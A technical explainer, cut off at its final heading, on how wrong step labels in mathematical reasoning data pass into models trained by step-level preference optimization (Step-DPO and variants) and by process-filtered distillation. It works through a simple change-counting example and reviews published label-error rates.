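# How Wrong Step Labels Pass Into Models Trained by Step-Level Preference Optimization and Distillation

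## How can a label on a reasoning step train a model without a reward model?

Large language models usually solve a mathematical problem by writing out a solution line by line. Developers can label these lines as right or wrong, or label one continuation as better than another, and train a model on the labels. They usually use the labels to train a reward model first, which is a separate network that scores the language model's output. Two families of methods don't use a reward model in the training loop. Step-level preference optimization raises the probability of a better line relative to a worse one. Process-filtered distillation trains a model to imitate solutions whose lines have passed a check. In both, a wrong label directly affects the weights of the model that people will use.

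A small problem makes the vocabulary concrete. Maya buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook for 5 dollars, and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. With the notebook, Maya spends 12 + 5 = 18 dollars.
3. Her change is 20 − 18 = 2 dollars.
4. The answer is 2.

The correct answer is 3. The only mistake is the total in line 2; lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from it. Each numbered line is a *step*, and the whole solution, from first step to final answer, is a *trace*. The *prefix* of a step is the problem plus all the steps before it, so the prefix of step 2 is the question about Maya and step 1.

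Researchers choose where one step ends and the next begins. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on its own line. In *PRO-Step* (2026), where models look up documents before answering, a step is an action, which can be a search, a piece of reasoning or an answer.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Suppose the model had kept its total of 18 and then written "20 − 18 = 3". The two errors cancel, so a checker that reads only the last line accepts the solution. A solution like this, with wrong steps but a correct final answer, is a *flawed-correct trace*. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reported separate error rates for final answers and traces for this reason.

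For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read solutions from a small model trained only on answer correctness and sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six kinds. Some errors happened not to affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. Others worked only because of the particular numbers, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. The most common kind, with 34 cases, was an algebraic step taken without checking that it was allowed. In 21 cases, the correct expression appeared after meandering reasoning that had not derived it, which the researchers call a miracle step.

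They also made the model answer without showing any working. For problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, against 63% for the other flawed-correct problems. They take this as a sign that the model had partly memorized the answers, which is consistent with the numbers but not proven by them. Larger models from 2025 also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions, Mang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. They had picked those questions because the small model's reasoning was flawed every time it answered them correctly, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

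### What a step label records

A *step label* judges one reasoning step given what comes before it. The label can be absolute (right or wrong) or comparative (better or worse than another step that follows the same beginning). Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral steps were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Human labelling at that scale is expensive, and much of the later work uses models or automatic procedures to label steps.

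The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates labels for correctness from labels for value. A correctness label records whether the step itself is valid. A value label estimates how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from that step, typically by letting a model finish the solution several times and counting the successes. A label made this way is called a *rollout label*. Step 2 in Maya's problem is incorrect, yet its value need not be zero, because a model that continues from it may notice the bad sum and redo it. A valid step can also have a low value if the model often makes mistakes in later steps.

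The labeller's instructions also affect which steps count as wrong. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists guessing and skipped steps as flaws, along with logical and arithmetic errors, so a miracle step counts as wrong even when the expression in it is true.

Papers differ in how they label steps after the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues gave those steps no training labels. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators located the first significant error and all later steps counted as incorrect, so the position of one error determines several labels. Under that convention, steps 3 and 4 are both labeled incorrect, even though 20 − 18 is 2.

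### The usual route, through a reward model

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a trace. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict the human label at the end of every step, and used the scores only to choose the best of many finished solutions.

The full method adds reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes new solutions, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. A wrong label can affect the policy only through the reward model, which has also learned from many other labels. Whether this indirect path protects the policy is an empirical question.

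### A preference loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate scorer. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as the usual route: earn a high reward while staying close to a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. That problem has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy itself:

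$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_r$ is the best policy for that reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The last term is hard to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

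A difference is all that a preference requires. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Putting the formula above into that model gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

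The symbols are as follows:

- $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Dividing by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ shows how far training has moved that probability, and $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of this ratio.
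- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural.
- $\beta$ is a positive number, set by the developer, for the cost of leaving the reference model. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in the probabilities already brings the loss down, so the policy tends to stay close.

DPO uses no separate reward model, but Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it still learns a reward, which is the scaled log-ratio in the formula. The policy's own weights encode this reward, so there is no second network to inspect or correct.

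Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, kept the DPO loss but replaced the prompt with the prefix and the two responses with two candidate next steps. They argued that most wrong solutions begin well, so rejecting the whole response also penalizes the sound steps at its start. According to Liu and colleagues, later work has extended step-level pairs from mathematics to agents that act over many turns, for instance on the web.

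In Maya's problem, the prefix is the question plus step 1. The preferred step is "12 + 5 = 17" and the dispreferred step is "12 + 5 = 18". Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the step with 17 and halves that of the step with 18. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the value Lai and colleagues used for all but their 72-billion-parameter models, the loss falls to about 0.45. With the labels swapped, doubling the probability of the step with 18 and halving that of the step with 17 would lower the loss by the same amount, because the formula has no term for whether the sum is correct.

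### Imitating traces that passed

The other direct route, distillation, needs no pairs. It trains a *student* model to imitate traces written by a *teacher* model, and the two can be the same model. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), a developer samples many traces and trains on those that pass a check. If the check covers only the final answer, flawed-correct traces get through. Process-filtered distillation also checks the steps, often with a PRM.

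Training then minimizes the ordinary next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imit}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{keep}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{keep}}$ is the set of problems with traces that passed, $y_t$ is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$ of the trace, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the trace. The loss is small when the student gives high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Lambert explains that this is the pretraining loss, except that prompt tokens do not count.

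The scorer does not appear in this formula because it is used only to select the data before training. A trace that barely cleared the threshold counts as much as one with a near-perfect score, and the student gets no feedback from the scorer on anything it writes itself. The pipeline may well include a reward model, but that model does not supervise the student.

The two losses also treat rejected steps differently. DPO lowers a rejected step's probability relative to the preferred step, while imitation ignores it because a discarded trace adds nothing to the loss. The imitation loss covers every token of an accepted trace, so it trains the model to produce the wrong step "12 + 5 = 18" as well as the correct step "4 × 3 = 12".

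### Four ways to get a label wrong

A *wrong step passed* is an incorrect step marked correct. In Maya's problem, the labeller approves step 2. If the filter checks only step labels and no other step is marked incorrect, the trace enters the student's training data. A check on the final answer would still reject this trace, since 2 is not 3, but it would miss the version in which two mistakes cancel out.

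A *right step failed* is the opposite mistake, where the labeller marks a correct step such as "4 × 3 = 12" as incorrect. This can happen with rollout labels when the model that finishes the solution keeps failing for reasons unrelated to the step. In imitation, the trace is lost, which matters more if the lost traces share a feature, such as an unusual method. In a preference pair, the damage can be more direct because the correct step may become the dispreferred one.

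A *misplaced first error* occurs when the labeller correctly judges a trace faulty but puts the first error at the wrong step. Here the labeller could easily choose step 3, where the change first comes out as 2. The false total in step 2 would then count as correct and be part of the prefix for a step-level pair built at step 3. Choosing step 1 would instead mark a sound step as wrong. Accuracy measured on whole traces misses both mistakes, because the labeller is right that the trace is faulty in either case. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that leading language models of the time struggled to locate the first wrong step even when given the reference solution.

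A *reversed pair* is a preference pair in which the worse step is marked as preferred. For example, after step 1, "12 + 5 = 18" might be preferred to "12 + 5 = 17". Accidentally swapping the two steps can cause this, but so can a labelling error combined with choosing the replacement step by its final answer. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks the step with 17 as incorrect, and the developer then looks for a replacement among continuations that end in the right answer. A continuation that writes 18 and then "20 − 18 = 3" does end in the right answer, so its first step becomes the preferred one, and the preference loss trains the model to prefer the false sum to the true one.

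## How are pairs of better and worse steps made?

Step-DPO (Lai et al., 2024) chooses the better step in each pair based on the answer it leads to. Later methods keep much of this procedure but change who or what labels the steps, and each choice of labeller introduces a different kind of mistake.

### The Step-DPO objective and pipeline

A training example for Step-DPO has four parts: a problem $x$, the correct opening steps $s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}$ of a solution, a preferred next step $s_w$ and a dispreferred next step $s_l$. In these symbols, the loss is:

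$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,s_{1:k-1},\,s_w,\,s_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{1:k-1})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{1:k-1})}\right)\right]$$

Here $s_{1:k-1}$ is the prefix, meaning the steps before step $k$. The loss is conditioned on this prefix and covers only the tokens of the two candidate steps. The method therefore depends on the labeller to ensure that the prefix is sound, that $s_l$ is wrong and that $s_w$ is right.

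Lai and colleagues make the pairs in three stages:

1. **Error collection.** The model solves problems with known answers. The prompt ends in "Step 1:", so the model numbers its steps. The researchers keep the solutions with a wrong final answer.
2. **Step localization.** A person or GPT-4 reads each solution from the top and stops at the first wrong step. That step becomes $s_l$, and the steps before it become the prefix. The scripts that Lai and colleagues released use GPT-4o here.
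3. **Rectification.** The same model continues several times from the prefix. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer and take the first step of one of them as $s_w$.

The pairs take little work to make because the labeller never has to write any mathematics. When every stage works, Maya's problem produces a pair as follows. The model's solution ends in 2, so it counts as an error. GPT-4 marks "12 + 5 = 18" as the first wrong step. The model then continues from step 1 again, writes "12 + 5 = 17" and finishes with 3. In the resulting pair, "12 + 5 = 17" is the better step and "12 + 5 = 18" is the worse one.

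### How a wrong step becomes the preferred one

The third stage labels a single step by checking the final answer, even though the steps in between also affect that answer. Suppose one continuation begins "12 + 5 = 16", but the model corrects the error two lines later and finishes with the correct answer, 3. The continuation passes the check, so its wrong first step becomes the preferred one. Both steps in the pair are then wrong, and training raises the probability of 16 relative to 18.

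A mistake in the second stage can do more harm. If GPT-4 locates the first error too late, at step 3, "20 − 18 = 2", the false total stays in the prefix. A continuation with correct arithmetic then gets 2 again, and the answer check rejects it. The check keeps only continuations that go back and repair the total or that write "20 − 18 = 3". If one of the latter supplies the preferred step, the pair favours a false subtraction over a true one.

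Marking the first error too early does less harm. If GPT-4 picks the correct step "4 × 3 = 12", the replacement is probably another correct way to price the pens, and training shifts probability from one correct step to another.

Lai and colleagues propose an extra filter, in which a person or GPT-4 removes pairs whose preferred step is incorrect. In the main text, they say only that such filtering may be needed, and they don't report how many pairs it removed. The instructions for the released scripts list no separate filtering stage between rectification and the final merge, though one of the scripts could include the filter.

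The filter would probably remove "20 − 18 = 3", because the step's own arithmetic is wrong, but it would not correct the 18 in the prefix. The filter also is not applied to the dispreferred step, so a correct step that GPT-4 had rejected would stay in the data.

### What the pairs achieved

The released dataset has 10,795 pairs. Lai and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models on worked solutions, then trained them on about 10,000 pairs. On MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems, the larger model, Qwen2-72B-SFT, rose from 61.7% to 64.7%, and the smaller one rose from 54.8% to 55.8%. They suggest that the method helps larger models more because those models have more untapped ability. But the largest MATH gain listed in their repository, from 53.0% to 58.6%, was for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

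They also compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO on whole solutions, using 5,000 pairs for each:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The advantage at 7 billion parameters is 40 problems out of 5,000, with no error bars. At 72 billion it is 80 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the comparison changes two things at once, because step pairs cover less text and also include GPT-4's judgement of where the error is. Pairs of whole solutions could be made with an answer check alone.

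In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote the preferred steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.1%, against 55.8% with steps from the pipeline. The researchers attribute this to the low probability a model gives to text it would not have written, which training struggles to raise. GPT-4's steps were presumably right at least as often as steps chosen by their final answer, so this may be the only experiment in the paper that changed the accuracy of the preferred step. But the writing style changed too, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy. The pipeline's data is also only loosely "self-generated", because the released training scripts use the same file of pairs for three different Qwen2 models.

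The main text reports no experiment that varies label accuracy, such as flipping a share of the pairs or comparing GPT-4's localizations with human ones. The three-point gain shows that the labels were good enough to help, but the additional gain from more accurate labels is unknown.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, found smaller gains from Step-DPO. They ran two released 7-billion-parameter models through the official evaluation script and measured MATH gains of 1.0 and 1.2 points. They then trained two more models on the same pairs. One gained 0.7 points and the other lost 0.8. Across the four models and two harder, out-of-distribution test sets, Step-DPO lowered five of the eight scores. All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't contradict the gain at 72 billion.

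### Making errors on purpose

Finding the first error is the hard part of the pipeline. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by starting from a solution with the right answer and making a wrong solution from it.

They first discard solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", a simple way to remove those that include a mistake and its correction. They then cut a correct solution after a random step $k$ and have the model continue from there at a raised temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and more randomness produces more mistakes. A constant high temperature produced garbled text, so they start at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. They keep a continuation if it ends in a wrong answer.

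The resulting pair compares everything after step $k$ in the two solutions, not just a single step from each. Lu and colleagues mix these pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs.

The preferred steps are reliable only if solutions with correct answers also have correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions and found errors in 2 of their 369 steps, or about 0.5%. That is reassuring for their data, though with so few errors the true rate could be nearly 2%. The problems came from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Most of the work also used solutions that combine text with code, where a computer does much of the arithmetic. A model that does arithmetic in prose has more chances to make a mistake.

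Steps on the dispreferred side are more likely to be mislabeled, because the researchers know the error comes somewhere after step $k$ but don't know where. If Maya's problem is cut after step 1, the model at the higher temperature might write "5 + 12 = 17" and then "20 − 17 = 4". The answer is wrong, so both steps become dispreferred, even though the first is correct.

Whether DPO penalizes a correct step that comes before the error depends on the step's wording. If both continuations begin with exactly the same text, that text's contributions to the loss cancel, because the loss subtracts one log-ratio from the other. But if the preferred solution says "12 + 5 = 17" and the dispreferred one says "5 + 12 = 17", the contributions don't cancel, and training lowers the probability of the second version along with that of the bad subtraction.

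Lu and colleagues compared their method with DPO on a similar amount of data. Their method scored higher on MATH for all three models, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. A model they had fine-tuned themselves scored 47.7% with their method and 45.7% with DPO, a second model scored 29.3% and 29.0%, and a third scored 43.3% and 41.1%. However, the third model had reached 42.9% with ordinary DPO on less data.

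### Weighting every step with a trained scorer

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO learns from only one step per solution and wastes the others. They also want to avoid using GPT-4. In Full-Step-DPO, a PRM scores every step of both solutions, and the scores determine how much weight each step gets in training. The PRM scores the steps before preference training begins, so the policy still learns from a fixed dataset.

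The PRM learns from very rough labels. Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step in a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. This avoids the extra completions that rollout labels normally need.

In Maya's original solution, "4 × 3 = 12" therefore gets a 0, as does every other correct step in a solution with a wrong answer. Much of this noise should average out, because the same multiplication also opens many successful solutions, where it gets a 1. A PRM trained on both kinds of solution will give the step a score that tends towards the share that succeeded. Averaging doesn't help when a wrong step regularly leads to the right answer. If the model has memorized that the answer is 3, and often writes "12 + 5 = 18" on the way, the false sum keeps getting 1s.

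For each problem, Xu and colleagues pick the four right-answer solutions with the highest average scores and the four wrong-answer solutions with the lowest, which makes 16 pairs. The weight of step $i$ in the preferred solution, $\alpha_i^w$, and in the dispreferred one, $\alpha_i^l$, is then:

$$\alpha_i^{w}=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},\qquad \alpha_i^{l}=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

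$r_i$ is the PRM's score for the step, between 0 and 1, and the sums run over the steps of the same solution. $\gamma$ sets how strongly the scores affect the weights. When $\gamma$ is zero, all steps get the same weight, and when it is very high, a single step gets all the weight.

The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so the scores have fairly little effect on the weights. The largest possible ratio between the weights of two steps in one solution is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Suppose the PRM gives the four steps of Maya's wrong solution sensible scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The correct first step still gets about 20% of the downward push, compared with 25% under equal weights, and the step with the false total gets about 28%. A low $\gamma$ limits the damage from an inaccurate score, but also the benefit of an accurate one.

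Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO on MATH for all four models tested. Qwen2-7B-SFT, for example, rose from 53.9% to 55.4% with Full-Step-DPO and to 54.9% with Step-DPO. We can't attribute the difference to the step weights alone, because the two methods also train on different pairs, and Full-Step-DPO makes up to 16 from each problem. Comparisons with ordinary DPO are even less reliable. DPO lowered the same model's score to 20.0% in Xu and colleagues' runs, whereas Lai and colleagues had measured a small gain with their own pairs.

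Xu and colleagues varied the quality of the PRM's labels by increasing the number of completions per step. They then measured how well the PRM picked the best of 15 finished solutions from an already trained model, and performance changed by only about one percentage point. The experiment doesn't show how labels made from fewer completions affect a policy that trains on the PRM's scores.

### Labels from repeated completions

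*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) compares Step-DPO with its own method, CU-DPO, which trains a model to choose among solution strategies. Mohsin, Umer and Fox used 450 problems and labeled steps following Math-Shepherd, which trains a PRM on rollout labels. At the step where two solutions diverged, the PRM's right-or-wrong labels determined which solution was better.

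A step counts as correct if it is consistent with the right answer across "at least k = 8 sampled completions". This wording leaves it unclear how many of the eight must succeed, and the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on that number. Suppose the model that completes the solutions gets from the correct step "12 + 5 = 17" to the right answer 90% of the time, and otherwise gets the subtraction wrong. If all eight completions must succeed, this step passes only $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the time. If one success is enough, it almost always passes, but a false step can pass too. For example, if the model recovers from "12 + 5 = 18" 10% of the time, that step passes 57% of the time.

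The stricter rule is the more natural reading, and under it the main danger is marking a correct step as wrong. The PRM may smooth out some of these errors, since it learns from many labels at once. But Mohsin and colleagues trained it on only roughly 450 solutions, all of one type, with one per problem.

Step-DPO with these labels still helped. On three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, from 42.1% to 44.3% and from 38.5% to 40.1%. Each test set had 150 problems, so the gains, averaged over three runs, were about four, three and two problems. CU-DPO alone did better, and adding Step-DPO to it raised scores by about two more points. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the two methods fix different failures. They did not check the step labels against human judgement, so Step-DPO's smaller gains could also reflect poor labels.

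For agents, Liu and colleagues describe a method called CausalFlow that tests steps more directly. It changes a suspect step to find out whether that step caused the failure, then pairs the wrong step with a validated correction. This should help with errors blamed on the wrong step, because the test identifies the step that changed the outcome. But if the validation relies on the outcome, a bad correction that happens to make the task succeed could still pass.

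### The model as its own judge

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained also supplies the labels, so it must first learn to judge steps. The researchers trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to find good and bad candidate steps. OpenAI's o1 then compared the candidates and explained its verdicts. They kept a comparison only if o1's verdict matched the PRM's and stayed the same when the candidates were shown in reverse order. That left 4,679 examples, most of which they used to teach the model to judge.

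From then on the model works alone. At each point in a solution it writes six candidates for the next step and compares them two at a time. The candidate with the most wins becomes the preferred step and the one with the fewest becomes the dispreferred step. The model adds the preferred step to the solution and moves on. If all six tie, it goes back one step and discards the pair it made there. It makes the pairs without using a reference answer. The researchers then train the model on the pairs with step-level DPO, and they run the whole cycle three times.

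The clearest risk is therefore reversed pairs, in which the worse step is marked as better. Suppose the six candidates in Maya's problem include both 17 and 18, and the step with 18 has the fuller explanation. If the model prefers that step for its explanation, it marks the wrong sum as best and may rank a correct one last. The wrong sum is then added to the prefix, and the model compares ways of subtracting 18 from 20. In Step-DPO, checking the final answer might have revealed the error, but here a solution that ends in the wrong answer, 2, can still supply a preferred step at every line.

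Another weakness of pairwise comparison is that it ranks steps without checking whether any of them is right. If six sums are all false, one is still labeled better unless they tie, and if all six are correct, training still makes the model less likely to produce the one labeled worse.

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless report steady improvement. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 51.3% after the initial training to 55.7% after three rounds. More than half of that gain comes from solving six more problems in two small competition sets, so the rise on MATH, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is better evidence. With an older form of self-rewarding, in which the model judges whole solutions, the average rose from 51.9% to 53.1%. At 72 billion parameters, the average fell from 57.1% to 55.8% with the older form but rose almost five points with the step-level version.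 The step judgements were evidently right often enough to be useful over three rounds. These results don't show whether that would hold over many more, since each round's judge has learned from labels that include the previous judge's mistakes.

| Method | Source of the step label | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | A person or GPT-4 finds the first error; the final answer selects the replacement | Wrong step passed as the preferred step; reversed pair after a late localization |
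| Step-Controlled DPO | The final answer, after a random cut and a raised temperature | Right step failed, before the actual error |
| Full-Step-DPO | A PRM trained on final-answer results | Right step failed, in solutions with wrong answers |
| Step-DPO with Math-Shepherd labels | A PRM trained on rollout labels | Right step failed if every completion must succeed; wrong step passed if one is enough |
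| Process-based self-rewarding | The model's own pairwise comparisons | Reversed pair, with the wrong winner kept in the prefix |

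## How often are step labels wrong, and in which direction?

Much of the evidence on step-label errors concerns rollout labels, because developers can make millions of them and researchers can check them against smaller sets of human labels. Rollout labels agreed with human judgement on 94% of steps in a 2024 test on school-level problems, but on less than 67% in a 2026 test on harder problems. Most of this gap seems to come from differences in the problems and in the model that finishes the solutions.

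### What a rollout label measures

A rollout label starts from the share of successes when a completing model finishes the solution $k$ times from the step being judged:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_i$$

$J_i$ is 1 if continuation $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. As $k$ grows, $\hat c$ approaches $c$, the probability that this model finishes correctly from this point. A threshold then turns the estimate into a label. Most commonly, the step passes if at least one continuation succeeds.

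Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) give the reasoning for this rule in *GLoRe*. A perfect solver could reach the answer from any valid step, so a single success suggests that the step is valid. They use an ordinary model with eight tries instead, and note that it may fail from a valid step or reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

If the continuations are independent, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-c)^k$. This gives the 57% in the earlier example, where the model repaired Maya's false total 10% of the time and had eight rollouts. In a much harder problem, the model might reach the correct answer from a right step only 20% of the time. All eight rollouts would then fail with probability $0.8^8$, or about 17%, and the right step would be marked wrong.

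Other rules give different errors for the same two steps:

| Rule for passing | Wrong step, repaired 10% of the time, passes | Right step, finished 20% of the time, fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 8 | 57% | 17% |
| 2 successes in 8 | 19% | 50% |
| 4 successes in 8 | 0.5% | 94% |
| 1 success in 16 | 81% | 3% |

A stricter threshold catches more wrong steps but also rejects more correct ones. Extra rollouts don't solve this, because they only give a better estimate of the model's chance of reaching the correct answer, which can be low after a correct step and high after a wrong one. With enough rollouts, the one-success rule accepts every wrong step the model can recover from.

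### First errors placed too early or too late

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how these errors are distributed using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, if any. Four open models served as completing models: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model made eight rollouts per step, and the first step with no successful rollouts counted as the first error.

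The researchers also had each model attempt every problem 16 times from scratch. They call the share of correct answers the model's "self-confidence", although it measures ability on that problem and isn't based on any confidence rating in the model's output.

Rollouts that place the first error too early label a correct step as wrong. Ding and colleagues call this under-estimation and found it mostly on problems that the completing model rarely solved. Rollouts that place the first error too late, or find none in a faulty solution, label at least one wrong step as correct. For the Qwen model, which is better at repairing mistakes, this over-estimation was concentrated on problems that the model usually solved. For the Llama model, it was spread more evenly.

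A strong completing model may recover from any false step on a very easy problem, while a weak one fails from every step on an olympiad problem. In both cases, the rollouts can't be used to tell good steps from bad ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that the labels are best when the model's ability matches the difficulty of the problem.

Even on problems that the models usually solved, the rollouts often placed the first error at the wrong step. They tended to place it slightly too late, and large misses were rarer than small ones. Overall, 56.2% of the labels from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.8% of those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were wrong. These rates appear to count whole solutions, so a solution counts as mislabeled if its first error is misplaced, even if most of its steps have the right label.

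Their fix has three parts:

- They drop problems on which the completing model has low self-confidence. On the rest, they accept solutions with right answers as entirely correct and run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers.
- For the two steps just before the apparent first error, they replace the right-or-wrong label with a number between 0 and 1, since the true error is often there.
- They calculate that number by dividing the step's success rate by the model's self-confidence on the problem, with a cap of 1. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time after a given step, the step gets 0.75.

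The method cut the share of mislabeled solutions to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Qwen probably kept more errors because its late placements occur on the problems that the filter keeps. Part of the improvement comes from discarding hard problems, which may be the ones a model can learn the most from.

A PRM trained on 197,000 of these examples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. It measures how well a PRM finds errors, so it doesn't show how the labels would affect a policy trained on them directly. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that solutions with flawed steps and right answers remain a problem, because their method accepts right-answer solutions without checking the steps.

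Like *SCAN*, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) compares a step with the starting point. It divides the success rate after a step by the success rate at the start of the solution, and sets the passing threshold by comparison with expert labels. This helps separate the two steps in the table above. Suppose the model solves Maya's problem 90% of the time from scratch and the harder problem 20% of the time. The false sum then scores 0.11 and the right step scores 1, though their raw success rates were only ten percentage points apart.

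### Wrong steps that later steps repair

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that whether a step is right doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so labels that change with the model must contain errors. They used seven Qwen2.5 models to finish solutions from part of the PRM800K test set, then compared the resulting rollout labels with the human labels. The two matched on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps.

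Larger models did little or no better. General-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%, while instruction-tuned mathematical models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both reached 66.5%. A likely explanation is that a stronger model fails less often when continuing from a right step but also recovers more often from a wrong one.

To test how much repairs matter, Xie and colleagues had another language model read each successful continuation. They counted a continuation as a failure for the step being labeled if a later step explicitly corrected that step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%. Later self-correction therefore explains some of the error, but about three labels in ten still disagreed with the human ones. The remaining errors presumably include correct steps from which the model could not reach the right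 answer, and wrong steps that it repaired without an explicit correction, for instance by using 17 in the subtraction after writing 18 for the total.

*Athena* (2025), a study of problems with images, gives some evidence that a stronger completing model makes labels more accurate. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 83.4% with the stronger model, and to 94.1% after a filter that kept only consistent labels. But the check covered only 50 problems, so the five-point gain from the stronger model could easily be chance.

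Steps that barely pass are particularly at risk of being wrong steps that the model later repaired. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a dataset of 565,096 solutions to problems with images. Each of its roughly 3.2 million steps had 16 rollouts, and a step passed if at least one of them succeeded. Under that rule, only 3.57% of steps counted as wrong. A wrong step that the model repairs in 5% of rollouts would pass about 56% of the time.

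Li and colleagues trained PRMs on different quarters of this data and tested them against human step labels. One quarter held the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and another favoured solutions with both passed and failed steps. Their shares of steps marked wrong were similar, at 12.6% and 11.0%, but their average success rates were 60% and 72%. The PRM trained on the mixed solutions did better. Both PRMs beat one trained on a random quarter, so extra examples of failed steps were useful despite the noise.

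The researchers infer that steps with only one or two successes behave like wrong steps labeled correct. The result fits that inference, but the two quarters also differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't compare the barely passing steps with human labels. The inference matters more for step-level preference pairs, because a developer who takes any passed step as the preferred one treats a barely passing step the same as one that always succeeds.

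### Can rollouts tell two steps apart?

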